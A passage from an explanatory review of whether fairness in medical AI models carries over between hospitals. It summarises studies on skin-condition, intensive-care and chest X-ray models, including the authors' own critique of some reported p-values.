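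Fairness researchers have also borrowed methods from robustness research. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that group DRO was arguably motivated by both fairness and generalization, and describes earlier work that used invariant risk minimisation to make comment filters fairer. In *FAIRM*, Li and Zhang (2024) designed a single method for both purposes, with mathematical guarantees if the training domains are diverse enough. They tested it on simulated data and images of handwritten digits, which are much simpler than medical records.

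The two fields can share a formula and still have different goals. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), in its summary of an early version of the work by Creager and colleagues, notes that a domain-generalization method is meant to do well on the test data, whereas a fairness objective depends on a worldview and on the context. A researcher can check whether a method works at a new hospital by trying it there, but no test set can establish whether two groups ought to have equal error rates or equal chances of selection.

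### Whether equal treatment at one hospital carries over to another

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) used two medical models to test whether fairness is a stable property of a model. If it were, a developer could check it once, at the hospital that supplied the training data.

The first model recognised skin conditions from photographs. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on another 1,924 cases from that service and 1,843 from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The second model used records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on records from general units and tested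 it on records from cardiac units in the same hospital, where patients have different illnesses.

| Model | Where tested | Largest accuracy gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US service (training source) | 1.05 points |
| Skin conditions | Colombia | 12.86 points |
| Long stays | General units (training source) | about 7 points |
| Long stays | Cardiac units | about 7 points |
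| Long stays, after equalising by age | General units | 0.8 points |
| Long stays, after equalising by age | Cardiac units | 11.4 points |

A developer who had checked the skin model only on US patients could reasonably have called it fair by age. The two test sets were about the same size, so extra noise in the Colombian results probably doesn't explain the difference.

The intensive-care model's accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both general and cardiac units, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served groups in the general units and the better-served groups in the cardiac units. When Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates by age in the general units, they nearly eliminated the accuracy gap there but widened it in the cardiac units, where the pattern of errors was different.

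They also worked out when such a correction should carry over. A gap in error rates stays the same if patients from the same group with the same outcome look alike to the model at both sites. Neither case met this condition. The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of skin conditions and sent different photographs, with more images per case for at least one condition. In intensive care, the cardiac patients differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatment. Fixing a gap at one site is guaranteed to help at another mainly when the sites differ only in the proportions of each group, which is rarely true of real hospitals.

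Two models are too few to show how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues, including Marzyeh Ghassemi of the OODSelect study, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race and sex together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They tested the models on five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each model, they calculated how much more often it wrongly cleared sick patients in one group than in another, on both the Boston X-rays and the others.

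Overall performance carried over well. For every combination of task and grouping, models that ranked sick patients above healthy ones more reliably in Boston also tended to do so elsewhere, much like accuracy on the line. Fairness carried over less consistently. The correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of race and sex. Of the 16 combinations, five had negative correlations and three had positive correlations below 0.5. In the negative cases, a hospital elsewhere that chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston would tend to get a larger gap than if it had chosen another.

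They found that models whose features revealed least about patients' age, race or sex had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and grouping. This made what the features revealed a somewhat better guide than the gap itself. The published p-values for this comparison are as small as 10⁻⁹⁴, but a rank test on two sets of 42 results could not produce a value that small. They seem to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages, which greatly exaggerates the certainty. A drawback is that models with smaller gaps often had less equal calibration, so the same risk score could mean different levels of risk for different patients.

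One of their models shows why an evaluator needs to break down results by hospital and sex together. It was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease, and there it missed disease in women and men at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A table by hospital would have shown only that the model did somewhat worse in Boston. A table by sex, with equal numbers from each hospital, would have shown a gap of about 1.6 points, which is too large for Stanford and too small for Boston.

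A row for each group at each hospital would show where such a gap lies, but only if someone recorded each patient's group. Of the six X-ray collections, only those from Boston and Stanford include race. The researchers could therefore check whether racial gaps in models trained in Boston carried over to Stanford, but they couldn't check this for Spain, Vietnam or the other US collections.
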